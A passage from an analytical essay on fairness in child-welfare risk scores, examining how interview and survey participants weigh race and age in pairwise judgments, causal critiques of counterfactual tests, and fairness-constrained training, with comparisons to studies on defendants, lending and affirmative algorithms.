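| 14 | Number of parents, child's age, child's gender | 5 younger boy with two parents first, 3 older girl with one parent first, 4 same label |

In the six rows where a majority agreed, between seven and nine people gave the same answer.

When only race differed, almost everybody chose the same label. When past referrals differed too, 11 people put the family with more referrals first, so a difference in race did not stop them from choosing between the families. When only age differed, people split almost evenly. In pair 14, more people again favored the younger child, but the children also differed in gender and number of parents, so it is unclear from the counts which difference people based their choices on.

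At least four people must have wanted a score to use a family's race and also wanted the two families in pair 3 to get the same label. These wishes are hard to combine, because a score that uses race, either to predict or to correct, will sometimes give such families different labels, as Oregon's did. Both can be met only if race is allowed to shift a score slightly but not to change the label.

The same reasoning works better for age. A person can think a 4-year-old is in more danger than a 12-year-old and still consider both cases high-risk, or neither. One student had called age "an important factor" in a score, but when age was the only difference between two cases, she said "it doesn't really feel right" to put one first. Cheng and colleagues report that everyone counted age among the most important facts, along with the type of allegation and past referrals. Pair 1 suggests that age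 mattered to several of them only in combination with something else.

Almost everybody agreed about past referrals, but a score that follows their answers can flag Black families more often than white families whose children are in equal danger. Suppose there are 100 families of each race, with children in equal danger, but people report Black families more readily, so 40 of the Black families and 20 of the white ones have an earlier referral. A score that flags every family with an earlier referral, whatever their race, would satisfy almost everybody's answers to pairs 3 and 7. It would also flag twice as many Black families as white ones, which nobody would notice by comparing two cards at a time.

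### Stories, decisive facts and points

Some participants built a story from the card and asked which child was in more immediate danger. One student wanted to know whether a report meant an inattentive babysitter or physical or sexual abuse. Another, who had casework experience, pointed out that families may receive public assistance for many reasons, so it could be a sign of struggle or a source of protection. This approach is probably the closest to how a good screener thinks, but two people looking at the same card may imagine, and so judge, quite different families.

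Others looked for one difference to decide by. In pair 6, a student decided by the type of allegation and saw no need to consider age. Another student compared two families that differed in income and past referrals, and chose the one that "already had a referral". People who reason this way may care about race or age but decide before considering them. Pair 7 therefore shows that past referrals mattered more than race, but it can't show that race didn't matter at all. Pair 3 is better evidence that race didn't matter, because there was no other difference to decide by.

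When no difference stood out, some people counted the differences on each side. The student who had skipped the age in pair 6 gave one family a point for race and the other family two points, one for public assistance and one for "socioeconomic factors", which are the three differences in pair 13. The student concluded that the second family should come first "because it's two to one".

Counting is easy to follow and is roughly what a regression formula does, except that the formula takes its weights from data. But the result depends on how the card divides the facts into fields. Public assistance and the wealth of the area both partly measure poverty, so the student counted poverty twice. If the card had combined them, the count would have been tied at one each.

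Giving race a single point also fits poorly with the student's general view that race should be among the most important factors and that people of colour should come before white people. If the student had counted points in pair 3, race would have decided the result by one point to none, and the student would have been one of at most two people who did not choose the same label there.

### What "social meaning" supports

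In pair 3, one family was African American and the other was white. The only Black participant, a student with casework experience, said that race "holds a lot of social meaning in America" and chose the same label for both families. Cheng and colleagues interpret this choice as a stand-in for making sure that the races get equal treatment.

Her premise is surely right, but equal treatment doesn't follow from it alone. The student who counted points also thought that race matters a lot in American life, and concluded that families of colour should come first. Age has plenty of social meaning too, and half the participants put the younger child first. An argument from social meaning to equal treatment must also include the claim that the meaning is unjust, or that it misleads people about which children are in danger. Even then, treating matched families alike doesn't guarantee equal treatment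 of the two groups, as the example with past referrals showed.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann turns this need for a second premise into a general theory. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. On this view, changing a person's race and checking whether the outcome changes is not enough to detect discrimination. One also needs an account of the social meanings that make up race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those meanings.

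### Can two families differ only in race?

One participant, a father of two, found cards with many differences tricky and thought it might be easier if only one fact changed. Such pairs are the easiest to answer, but they are arguably the hardest to interpret.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct it at causal models, which researchers draw as boxes joined by arrows. These models assume "modularity", which means that one part of the system can change without changing the others. A model might have an arrow from race to neighbourhood and another from race to the decision. To find the direct effect of race, the researcher holds neighbourhood fixed and switches race.

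Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is sex, but they explain the problem with religion. A Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from Mass, the pope and the resurrection. They think race is similar, because some of what researchers list as its effects, such as patterns in where people live and how others treat them, is part of what race is.

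If they are right, pair 3 removes much of what it is meant to test. It compares a Black family and a white family with the same neighbourhood wealth, history of public assistance and past referrals, in a country where all three differ greatly by race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), which reviews work on social categories in philosophy and the social sciences, goes further, warning that such comparisons may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

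In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) turn to the person who reads the file. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a woman waves a small stick and moves her lips. Onlookers see a witch casting a spell if they notice her pointed hat, but a woman talking to herself if she makes the same movements without it. The paper also cites evidence, including an experiment in which people were more likely to consider a push violent when the person pushing was Black.

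Some interview participants filled in details when the cards gave little information. This is a concern because they may have imagined different circumstances for two families whose cards showed the same information. For example, if both cards recorded a report of rough handling, a participant might have pictured a worse incident for one family than for the other.

### Replies to the argument

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends single-attribute tests by being more careful about what they change. The paper discusses a well-known experiment in which economists sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. The economists changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and the employers' replies showed whether they treated applicants differently because of it. The test works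 even if race is entirely a social construct.

Switching a signal works only when researchers can isolate it. Weinberger's example of failure is a play that restaged the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 with the genders swapped, the actors copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not prove that gender made no difference to the real Clinton, because people read a smile differently on a man. When gender affects how people read every gesture, researchers cannot switch the signal of gender separately.

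Pair 3 is much closer to the résumés than to the play because race is one entry on a card, so it is a reasonable test of whether people react to that entry. A caseworker in a family's living room is in a situation more like the play, where accent, furniture and the way a parent talks to a child may all be tied to race. Testing a computer program is simpler still, since anyone with access can change the race field, run the program again and compare the scores. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is compatible with running this test, but it limits what one may conclude if the scores match.

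Weinberger also makes a practical argument that seems decisive against giving up such tests altogether. American law generally lets an employer reject someone out of plain dislike but not because of race. If nobody could separate a person's race from everything else about them, courts could not tell the two reasons apart and so could not enforce the legal protection.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reply. It accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that race consists of many lower-level facts, and treats race as a summary of them, as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it makes sense to say that it pecks because the object is red, since every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect. Race can be a cause in the same way if different ways of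 changing it have roughly the same effect, but they may not. In the résumé experiment, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, but changing the applicant's university from Howard, which is historically Black, to Harvard might have had quite a different effect.

Somebody therefore has to decide which facts change along with race and which stay fixed, and Mossé and colleagues argue that this is partly a moral decision. They also warn that matched pairs can be unrepresentative. In the ACLU's audit of Allegheny County's tool, about 20% of non-Black households had no member who had ever been eligible for public benefits, compared with 3% of Black households. Matching two families on having no such record would therefore compare a fairly ordinary white family with a very unusual Black one.

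An unusual family can still fairly complain if it is flagged when a white family with the same record would not be. But pair 3 does not show whether the record is equally reliable for both families, since uneven reporting may make the same past referrals a weaker sign of danger for the Black family. Most participants thought that the race entry alone should not change the label. That is a sensible minimum, but it leaves open the harder question of how far to trust the other entries for each family.

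### Is age different?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast sex and race with attached earlobes, a trait that has no social meaning in our society. Turning someone down for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be the special kind of wrong that worries people about race. It could become that kind of wrong if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and others came to expect less of them.

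Age is somewhere in between. A four-year-old is smaller and easier to injure than a 12-year-old in any society. But law and custom determine when a child starts school, when parents may leave a child at home alone, and whether adults believe what a child tells them. One student who favoured the younger child said that a 12-year-old could more easily say what was happening and would know better what was right and wrong. Those abilities come partly from growing up and partly from what adults have taught the child.

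A child's age is at least as hard to isolate as race, because changing only the age on a card changes what the other facts mean. Two past referrals for a one-year-old mean two in a single year, while for a 15-year-old they may mean one every seven or eight years. A report that a parent left a child alone overnight describes an emergency if the child is four and perhaps a lapse if the child is 16. Weinberger notes in passing that age raises the same difficulty as race.

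The better distinction, which came up with the Danish model, is between a child's need and how readily other people notice or report it. When a past referral means something different for a Black family, that is mostly because of how other people have treated the family. A night alone is more dangerous for the four-year-old because of what a child that age is able to do, so the six who put the younger child first can argue that the same report indicates more danger when the child is younger. The same argument doesn't justify using the age of a parent or an alleged perpetrator.

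### Help or scrutiny

In the interviews, prioritizing a case meant that only that case should be labelled high-risk. Allegheny County and its critics disagree about whether the label helps or burdens a family, and the participants may have disagreed too.

The student who counted points wanted scores "targeted to help people", so the student probably meant the point for race as a way to help. Someone who also wanted to make up for past injustice, but saw investigations as an intrusion, would have given the point to the white family. A third person might put the Black family first, as the student did, but out of prejudice against Black parents. The researchers could have distinguished that answer from the student's only by the reasons each person gave aloud.

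Choosing the same label for both families avoids this problem, because it treats them equally whether a flag is good or bad. The agreement on pair 3 is therefore easier to interpret than any answer to pair 13.

The ambiguity also matters less for age. If a baby comes first, the baby gets the protection, while most of the disruption falls on the parents, who are in a different age group. With race, the protection and the disruption usually fall on the same group. Putting Black families first means more visits to Black children who may need help and to Black parents who may not want them, so a person can't favour the group without deciding which of these matters more.

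### From answers to training constraints

Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could use the pair judgments when they retrain a risk model. If a participant put case A before case B, the model would have to give A a higher risk score than B. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) had already described how to train a model under constraints like these.

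Let h(x) be the probability that the model flags case x. Suppose some people think that case j should be flagged at least as readily as case i. The model must then satisfy

h(i) − h(j) ≤ γ + α.

Here γ is a small tolerance that applies to every pair, and α is the amount by which the model exceeds it for this pair. Each α gets a weight w, the share of people who hold that view. Training looks for the model with the fewest errors whose average weighted excess stays below a limit, η:

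Σ wα / (number of ordered pairs) ≤ η.

In each round, the program raises the penalty on constraints that the current model breaks, then fits a new model that keeps both errors and penalties low. After the last round, it averages the models from all the rounds. Jung and colleagues prove that the result comes close to the best accuracy possible under the constraints, and that the constraints hold about as well for new cases of the same kind.

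In Pair 1, for example, each answer of "same label" would become two constraints, one in each direction. Six people put the younger child first and five chose the same label, so all eleven support the constraint that the younger child should be flagged at least as readily as the older one, and its weight is 11/12. Only the five support the reverse constraint, so its weight is 5/12. With a tolerance of 0.05, a model that flags the older child 60% of the time and the younger one 40% of the time exceeds the first constraint by 0.15, for a weighted penalty of about 0.14. If the two rates were swapped, the model would exceed the reverse constraint by the same amount, but the weighted penalty would be only about 0.06.

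Although the twelve people split almost evenly, nearly all of them agreed that the older child should not come first. The Danish pilot formula would have put the older child first, because it gave teenagers higher scores than otherwise identical babies.

Six people wanted only the younger child flagged, but Jung and colleagues' constraints don't capture that strict preference, because flagging both children equally often also satisfies them. Cheng and colleagues' version does require a higher score for the younger child. With a threshold of 12, however, scores of 16 for the younger child and 14 for the older would still give both the same label. This formally satisfies both groups, but the six would not get the single flag they asked for.

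Jung and colleagues' own questions also depend on everyone knowing which outcome is good, such as getting a loan. Here, people would have to agree on whether a flag is good for a family before they could be asked whether one family should be treated "as well as" another.

Weighting each view by its support is only one way to handle disagreement. Cheng and colleagues mention another, the Borda rule, in which each person ranks the cases, higher-ranked cases earn more points, and the points are added up. With only two cases, this is a majority vote, so on pair 1 the six would outvote the five. The rule has no natural way to count people who want a tie.

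The other option they mention is to have people discuss their disagreements. That is slow, but it could reveal that two people with opposite answers want the same thing, as with help and scrutiny. An agency could limit the discussion to the pairs whose constraints conflict most with accuracy. When Jung and colleagues tried their method with 43 people and criminal-justice data, a small share of the constraints caused most of that conflict.

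Developers also have to decide what a card stands for. Because the cards left out most of the county's attributes, a single card matches many real families. Cheng and colleagues point out that a preference for case A could mean a higher average score for all the families who match its card, or higher scores for typical ones. A model could meet the first requirement by giving a few of those families extremely high scores and leaving the rest unchanged.

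The method's constraints only order pairs, so some complaints don't fit it. One student called a low-risk label unfair because the child had a single parent who was accused in the report of substance abuse. She thought the prediction was wrong and wasn't comparing the child with anyone.

The constraint from pair 7 would be the most awkward because so many people supported it. With a weight of at least 11/12, it would push the model to rank families with more past referrals higher, whatever their race. If people report Black families more readily, developers who followed the participants' judgments would build the racial gap into the score.

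## How judgments differ with other participants and other decisions

Eleven of the 12 people in the 2021 interviews put the family with more past referrals first. But in a later study, the director of a private child-welfare agency, who had been in foster care herself, thought that six open cases meant the system had failed to help a family six times, and that nothing could be learned about the family from the number.

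Most of the 12 participants were students. Two other teams worked with families who had been through the child-welfare system and with experienced staff. Further studies covered decisions about courts, loans and jobs, where age in particular can mean something different.

### Families and workers who know the system

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, report on workshops with 83 people, including families involved in the child-welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The workshops took place in New Zealand and the United States, according to *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, a project page from CSDA, a research centre at Auckland University of Technology. Participants worried about biased workers and biased data. Brown and colleagues concluded that people were uncomfortable with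 algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system, and recommended more transparency and better communication.

Two members of the team, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had helped build the Allegheny tool. The team also worked with an agency that was developing a score, and asked participants about particular design choices. This is a sensible way to improve a score, but researchers can't learn much from it about whether people want one.

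One scenario concerned the mother's age, which Allegheny County and New York City have both used as an input. In the slide presentation *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to tell a young mother that mothers like her had a one in five chance of losing their child to care. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool in this setting.

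People may accept a mother's youth as a reason to offer her help and still resent a prediction about her based on the same fact. An agency could avoid offending people by sending the offer without mentioning the score, but that would hide what participants objected to. Brown and colleagues recommend both transparency and reassuring communication, but in this case the two conflict.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use these scores at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, most of them Black or Latina women in New York or California. Fourteen were parents affected by the child-welfare system, and 20 had worked for a child-welfare agency or studied child social work, with some overlap. Only two knew much about the technology, so each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation.

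Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current scores would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child-welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

Participants thought racial bias came mainly from laws and policies that treat poor and Black families differently, and from the people who report families, neither of which a score changes. A score also leaves workers free to act on their own prejudices, and it is based on what one participant called "dirty" data. A parent whose child had gone into foster care said, "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions and program the computers," and objected that officials could use the score to avoid responsibility.

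Some people who use a score at work share some of these suspicions. Most of the Allegheny County workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed for their 2022 study thought the tool was racially biased, because it uses variables that correlate with race. In their experience, it often scored families too high if they had many past reports, criminal records or public medical records. One worker thought a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. The county's own figures suggest this worker was wrong about many such families, but the workers' broader point about system records agrees with the ACLU's audit.

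Ten participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops said that scores should not use demographic data or zip codes. One parent thought it unfair to expect her to have a case because many of her neighbours had had one. Another complained that even without a computer, "they're still looking at your age".

The parent was talking about a parent's age, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 2021 interviews, where only two of the 12 people wanted a score to ignore the child's age. Someone can think that a baby needs protection sooner than a teenager and that an agency should not judge a mother by her age. Stapleton and colleagues do not report any objection to giving babies priority.

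A ban on demographic data would also rule out corrections like Oregon's, which require data on race. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' advice conflicts with research that recommends using demographic data to reduce disparities. Participants who distrust the agency could fairly reply that they would have to trust it to use race only in their favour.

### Why some people rejected the score altogether

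Most fairness criteria compare how a score treats two groups, but many of the workshop participants cared more about how many families the agency investigates. Suppose a score wrongly flags 10% of low-risk families in each of two groups, and the agency then lowers its threshold until the score wrongly flags 20% in each. If the score also misses equal shares of high-risk families in both groups at each threshold, it satisfies equalized odds before and after the change, even though twice as many families face a needless investigation after it.

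Participants, including workers, said that agencies often punish families rather than support them. One parent said that after they called a domestic-violence hotline for help, the agency investigated and removed the child. If investigations often end like that, making the score equally accurate for Black and white families is only a small improvement. Participants feared that scores would bring more families into the system and keep them there longer.

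The 2021 interviews had no good way to record the view that no algorithm should be used. Every general question asked what a fair algorithm should do, so a participant who held this view could only say yes, say no or decline to answer. A "no" to statistical parity from that participant would look the same as one from someone who wanted the most accurate score possible.

The workshop participants had other uses in mind for the data. Some wanted to evaluate agencies, foster homes and the people who report families. Two suggested a program for mandated reporters, such as teachers, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse. The program would advise them when a family needs a service rather than a report. Others wanted to give families the money that agencies spend on scores. Allegheny County, for example, paid the developers of its score more than $1 million.

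Cheng and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that earlier research found families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of risk scores. Several workshop participants likewise would accept a score that decided who gets services first, but others feared that even this use would expand surveillance. A parent said that the need for support makes communities "hide in their struggles", because asking for help can lead to a report.

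A child-welfare flag can bring a family both help and surveillance. Several of the New York City parents whom Washington interviewed said that a flag from the city's child-welfare agency had raised their priority for public housing. Others said that the agency's involvement had increased the danger they faced from domestic violence. People who have been through the system may therefore disagree at least as much as the students did about whether a flag is good for a family.

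Some participants also judged the score separately from the agency. Two child-welfare professionals wanted to abolish the system but still saw a place for the tools. One parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. Another participant thought that larger reforms would take years and that scores with the right data could reduce bias in the meantime.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these scores at all. Their workshops are good evidence that well-informed people have coherent reasons for rejecting the scores, but weaker evidence that those people are right about the effects. Scores did not lead to more investigations overall in Allegheny County or in the Colorado trial, although the fear that they would bring in more families could still come true elsewhere.

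The findings also depend on who took part. More than a third of participants were recruited through an organisation for affected parents, and most of the others heard about the study from the researchers' contacts. Few were former foster children, who might worry more about dangers that agencies miss. The recommendations also fit each team's starting position. Brown and colleagues, who worked with an agency, recommended better communication, while Stapleton and colleagues, who worked independently, recommended against the tools. Both teams found deep distrust of the agencies, so that finding is more secure than either recommendation.

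### Pairs of defendants

Some American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of defendants to study which facts make two people similar enough to deserve the same label. This is the same problem as choosing the distance d in individual fairness.

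They recruited Americans with a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of the 234 who passed their attention checks. Everyone judged the same 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. A computer model had labelled one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, based on the predicted chance of an arrest for a violent offence within a year. Participants said whether the difference was fair.

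The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Every group saw the class of each defendant's current charge, the type of offence, and the numbers of past arrests and convictions. One group saw nothing else, and the others also saw each defendant's race, sex or age group.

For this test, the researchers chose defendants with very similar records, so giving them different labels should look unfair. If participants call the different labels fair more often once they see the defendants' ages, then age has made the defendants seem less alike.

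| Shown besides criminal history | Participants | Answers of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 54.0% |
| Race | 57 | 55.9% |
| Sex | 56 | 54.2% |
| Age group | 60 | 58.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The largest difference from the first group, for age, has a p-value of 0.064, or 0.38 after correcting for six comparisons.

These averages could hide a large effect, however. Age might make a high-risk label seem fairer when the younger defendant has it and less fair when the older one does. Suppose the younger defendant has the label in six pairs, the older one has it in four, and the defendants in the other four pairs are the same age. If seeing ages raises "fair" answers from 54% to 64% in the six pairs, lowers them from 54% to 44% in the first four, and doesn't change them in the same-age pairs, the average over all 14 pairs rises by only about 1.4 points.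 Nguyen and colleagues do not report the results by direction, so the averages are weak evidence that people ignored age or race.

The participants' explanations are more informative. Participants could earn a bonus by explaining an answer. The researchers searched these explanations for the words "race", "sex" and "age", then judged whether the attribute had affected the participant's answer. The counts below were calculated from the researchers' percentages.

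| | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that mention the attribute | 13 | 21 | 66 |
| Affected the answer, which was "fair" | 0 | 3 | 41 |
| Affected the answer, which was "unfair" | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| No effect, answer "fair" | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| No effect, answer "unfair" | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Race affected the answer in two of the 13 reasons that mention it, and age affected the answer in 52 of the 66 that mention age. A typical comment on race was that it "shouldn't be a factor in deciding". People who mentioned age mostly used it to justify the different labels, arguing that younger defendants are less mature and have more years left to commit crimes.

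Age could also count against a high-risk label. One participant pointed out that an older defendant's conviction might be more than 20 years old. Age changes what the rest of the record means here, just as two past referrals mean something different for a baby than for a teenager.

These counts have limitations. Only 60 people saw ages, so some of them must have given more than one of the 66 reasons. Explanations were optional, and people may have avoided writing about race because the subject is sensitive. A search for the word "race" could also miss a comment that mentioned only a "Black" or "white" defendant. But the difference between two in 13 and 52 in 66 is large enough that it would remain even if these problems had distorted the counts considerably.

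Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a measure of similarity should include age and sex but leave out race. Their experiment does not support that conclusion by itself, because it found no significant effect for any of the three. They rely mainly on legal and moral arguments. Courts scrutinise the use of race more strictly than the use of age or sex. They also argue that age and sex are linked to violence, whereas the link between race and violence may come from historical discrimination and disadvantaged neighbourhoods. This resembles the argument that the age gap in maltreatment reflects real danger while the racial gap partly reflects how people treat families. Nguyen and colleagues' argument about violence may well be correct, but it needs evidence about crime rather than opinions.

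Being young also has opposite implications in the two settings. Young defendants seem more dangerous to others, and a high-risk label may keep them in jail, whereas young children seem more in need of protection, which the label is supposed to bring. Support for using age in a score could therefore mean wanting to burden the young in one setting and help them in the other.

### Predicting a crime and deserving leniency

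Youth can also count in a defendant's favour when people are asked what the defendant deserves. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first asked whether it was ethically acceptable for each of five attributes to affect the decision about a defendant. Participants then chose which defendant deserved more leniency in each of 25 pairs, and which would benefit more from the decision in another 25.

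Most participants said that race should not affect the decision. Opinions on age were mixed, but on average participants considered it relevant. These two results match the child-welfare interviews.

The choices between defendants did not follow these stated views very closely. Yaghini and colleagues estimated how much weight, δ, each attribute carried, using the model

P(choose defendant 1) = Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂)).

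x₁ and x₂ are lists of the two defendants' attributes, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. A positive weight on an attribute means that people found a defendant with it more deserving of leniency.

| Attribute | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Not white | 0.11 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Each prior offence | −0.25 |
| Reoffended within two years | −0.41 |
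| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |

If two defendants differ only in race, these weights give a chance of Φ(0.11), or about 54%, that a participant favours the one who is not white. If they differ only in age, the chance of favouring the younger one is about 55%. These percentages are rough because the method limits how large the weights can be. Even so, people gave race nearly as much weight as age, although most had just said that race should not count.

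The averages also combine groups that disagreed. Liberal participants gave race fairly large weight, while conservatives gave it almost none. Younger participants saw being young as a reason for leniency, while older ones leaned slightly the other way. About 65% of the sample was liberal, roughly twice the national share, so a more representative sample would probably have given race less weight.

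Participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues used youth mostly to justify a high-risk label. The results probably differ because participants in the study by Yaghini and colleagues knew whether each defendant had reoffended. They didn't need youth to predict reoffending, so it could only affect their view of what the defendant deserved. Child-welfare scores also mix prediction with moral judgment. A baby may be more likely to suffer abuse, or may have a stronger claim to protection at the same level of risk.

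Yaghini and colleagues build that distinction into their definition of fairness. People who deserve the same should face the same prospects, whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d).

Here u is the benefit or harm a person receives, F is how it is distributed, d is what the person deserves, and c and c′ are two sets of circumstances that should not matter. Equalized odds is the special case in which the circumstance is the person's group, the benefit is the label, and only the actual outcome determines what the person deserves. Applying it to age means assuming that a baby and a teenager who would both be removed from home equally deserve to be flagged. Eight of the 12 people in the 2021 interviews supported equalized odds by age, but probably not all of them would accept that assumption.

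An earlier experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, which Yaghini and colleagues cite, found that statistical parity best matched lay people's views of fairness. The 2021 interviews did not support this finding, but for race they are weak evidence either way because equalized odds had a lead of only two people.

The difference in method may explain part of the conflict. The older experiment inferred people's criterion from which of two algorithms they considered more discriminatory, while Cheng and colleagues explained each criterion and asked about it directly. People who compare two lists of labels can easily count how many members of each group got the bad label, which is what statistical parity measures. The same people might well say yes if asked whether a score should be "equally accurate" for everyone.

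### Choosing criteria for loans

In lending, people seem even less attached to statistical parity. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without training in AI to check a credit model for fairness. The model labelled applicants in a well-known German dataset as having good or bad credit. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose which of 20 attributes to protect, picked a fairness criterion for each, and set how much unfairness they would tolerate. They could use eight ready-made criteria or invent their own.

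The researchers analysed the choices of 26 people, who made 128 pairings of an attribute with a criterion. Twenty of them used different criteria for different attributes. Nobody chose statistical parity for any attribute.

The most popular choice, with 31 pairings, was "counterfactual fairness", which in this study meant that an applicant's label should stay the same if only one attribute changed. Participants often chose it for age, and those who did accepted, on average, a deviation of only 6% from perfect fairness. A score that does not use age passes this test automatically, so these participants wanted something close to unawareness.

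Age was one of the attributes people most wanted to protect. Twenty of the 26 selected it, compared with 21 for gender and 21 for being a foreign worker. One participant said that lenders should look at whether applicants can pay back the loan, not how old they are. In child welfare, by contrast, most of the 12 people thought a score should be free to use age. The dataset has no field for race, so it is not possible to tell from the study whether people would treat race and age differently in lending. Being a foreign worker may be related to race, but it is a poor substitute for it.

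Luo and colleagues contrast their results with the 2021 interviews, in which they say participants kept the same preferences across attributes. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because participants in that study could be highly consistent overall and still make an exception for age.

The tasks also differed. Cheng and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each of three criteria, so a person could support all three for every attribute. The lending participants matched each attribute to one of nine options and made about five such choices each, so they had many more chances to switch. Luo and colleagues also excluded four people who cared only about which facts the model used, and some answers from three others who wanted the model to ignore certain facts. Those exclusions suited a study of outcomes, but they removed the kind of answer that had differed most between race and age in child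 welfare.

The same group had already tried to settle such disagreements by discussion. In *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), 18 people chose their own criteria for a credit model and then met in teams to negotiate a shared criterion. An agency could do the same for a child-welfare score, but the teams would first have to agree on whether a flag helps a family, whereas teams discussing credit can assume that getting a loan is good.

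### Favouring a disadvantaged group

Some of the people in the 2021 interviews wanted a score to use race to correct past discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested reactions to that idea among a much larger group in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). They ran one experiment on hiring with 598 Americans and another on bail with 595.

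Each participant read about an algorithm that scored job applicants or defendants. In one version, which the researchers call "affirmative", the algorithm gave members of historically marginalised groups priority over others with similar records. In another it favoured historically privileged groups, and in a third it treated everyone equally. A fourth version left out how the algorithm treated different groups. The descriptions did not name any group, so participants decided for themselves who was marginalised. About 82% named racial minorities.

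In both experiments, people rated the algorithm that treated everyone equally above the affirmative one, which favoured the disadvantaged, and the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged. They rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one for hiring, but rated the two about the same for bail.

In the bail experiment, participants who were not white considered the affirmative algorithm fairer and more objective than white participants did, and trusted and supported it more. In hiring, judgments differed by political views instead, with more liberal participants trusting and supporting the affirmative algorithm more. Both differences were small compared with the effect of which kind of algorithm participants read about.

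Lima and colleagues also told some participants that certain groups had long faced discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this had no significant effect on how they rated any of the algorithms. The message was only two paragraphs long, and a personal story might have more effect. But a leaflet explaining the history of child welfare would probably win an agency little support for a racial correction.

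Equal treatment may also be popular partly because of how it was described. The description said that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend people regardless of their group, and did not mention any drawbacks. The question about equalized odds in the 2021 interviews did not mention any either.

### The decision, the participants or the wording

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their main results is risky. A few comparisons within a single study come closer to isolating one cause.

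The best evidence on how judgments vary with the decision comes from Lima and colleagues, who used nearly the same text for hiring and bail. Participants rated affirmative algorithms higher than discriminatory ones only in hiring. Those in the bail experiment were about three years older on average and slightly more conservative, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. If support for favouring a disadvantaged group can vary this much between two decisions, results from either one are a poor guide to child welfare.

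In the bail experiment, white and non-white participants responded differently to the same description. The 2021 interviews could not have detected such a difference, because only one of the 12 participants was Black. Race could also have contributed to the hostility in the workshops of Stapleton and colleagues, where most participants were Black or Latina, but so could their far greater experience of the system and the different question the researchers asked them.

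The wording and format of a question can change the answer even when the people and the decision stay the same. Participants in the sentencing study mostly called race irrelevant but, on average, gave it some weight when they compared defendants. At least four people in the child-welfare interviews did the opposite. In general, they did not want a score to ignore race, but they chose the same label for two families that differed only in race. An agency that asked only one kind of question would be misled about what people want.

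People seem more willing to use age than race in several settings. Nguyen and colleagues asked 234 participants which facts a model should use to predict violent crime, and 35.5% chose age while 6.0% chose race. The results of the sentencing study and the 2021 interviews also suggest this.

People's willingness to use age is much less certain. Ten of the 12 people in the 2021 interviews did not ask a score to ignore the child's age, but nearly two thirds of the people in the defendant study did not select age as an input. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since a person with no strong view would leave age unselected in the defendant study and would not ask the score to ignore it in the interviews. The participants also differed. The decision probably matters too, because people could easily explain why a small child needs protection, while the lending participants saw no good reason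 to count a borrower's age.

People seem to want a believable reason why the attribute matters to the decision, and a correlation may not be enough. Many of the lending participants would probably object to the use of age even if a lender found that it predicts repayment. If that is right, acceptance of a child's age does not extend to a parent's age, for which the reason is much less obvious. Neither the 2021 interviews nor the later surveys asked people whether a score should use a parent's age.
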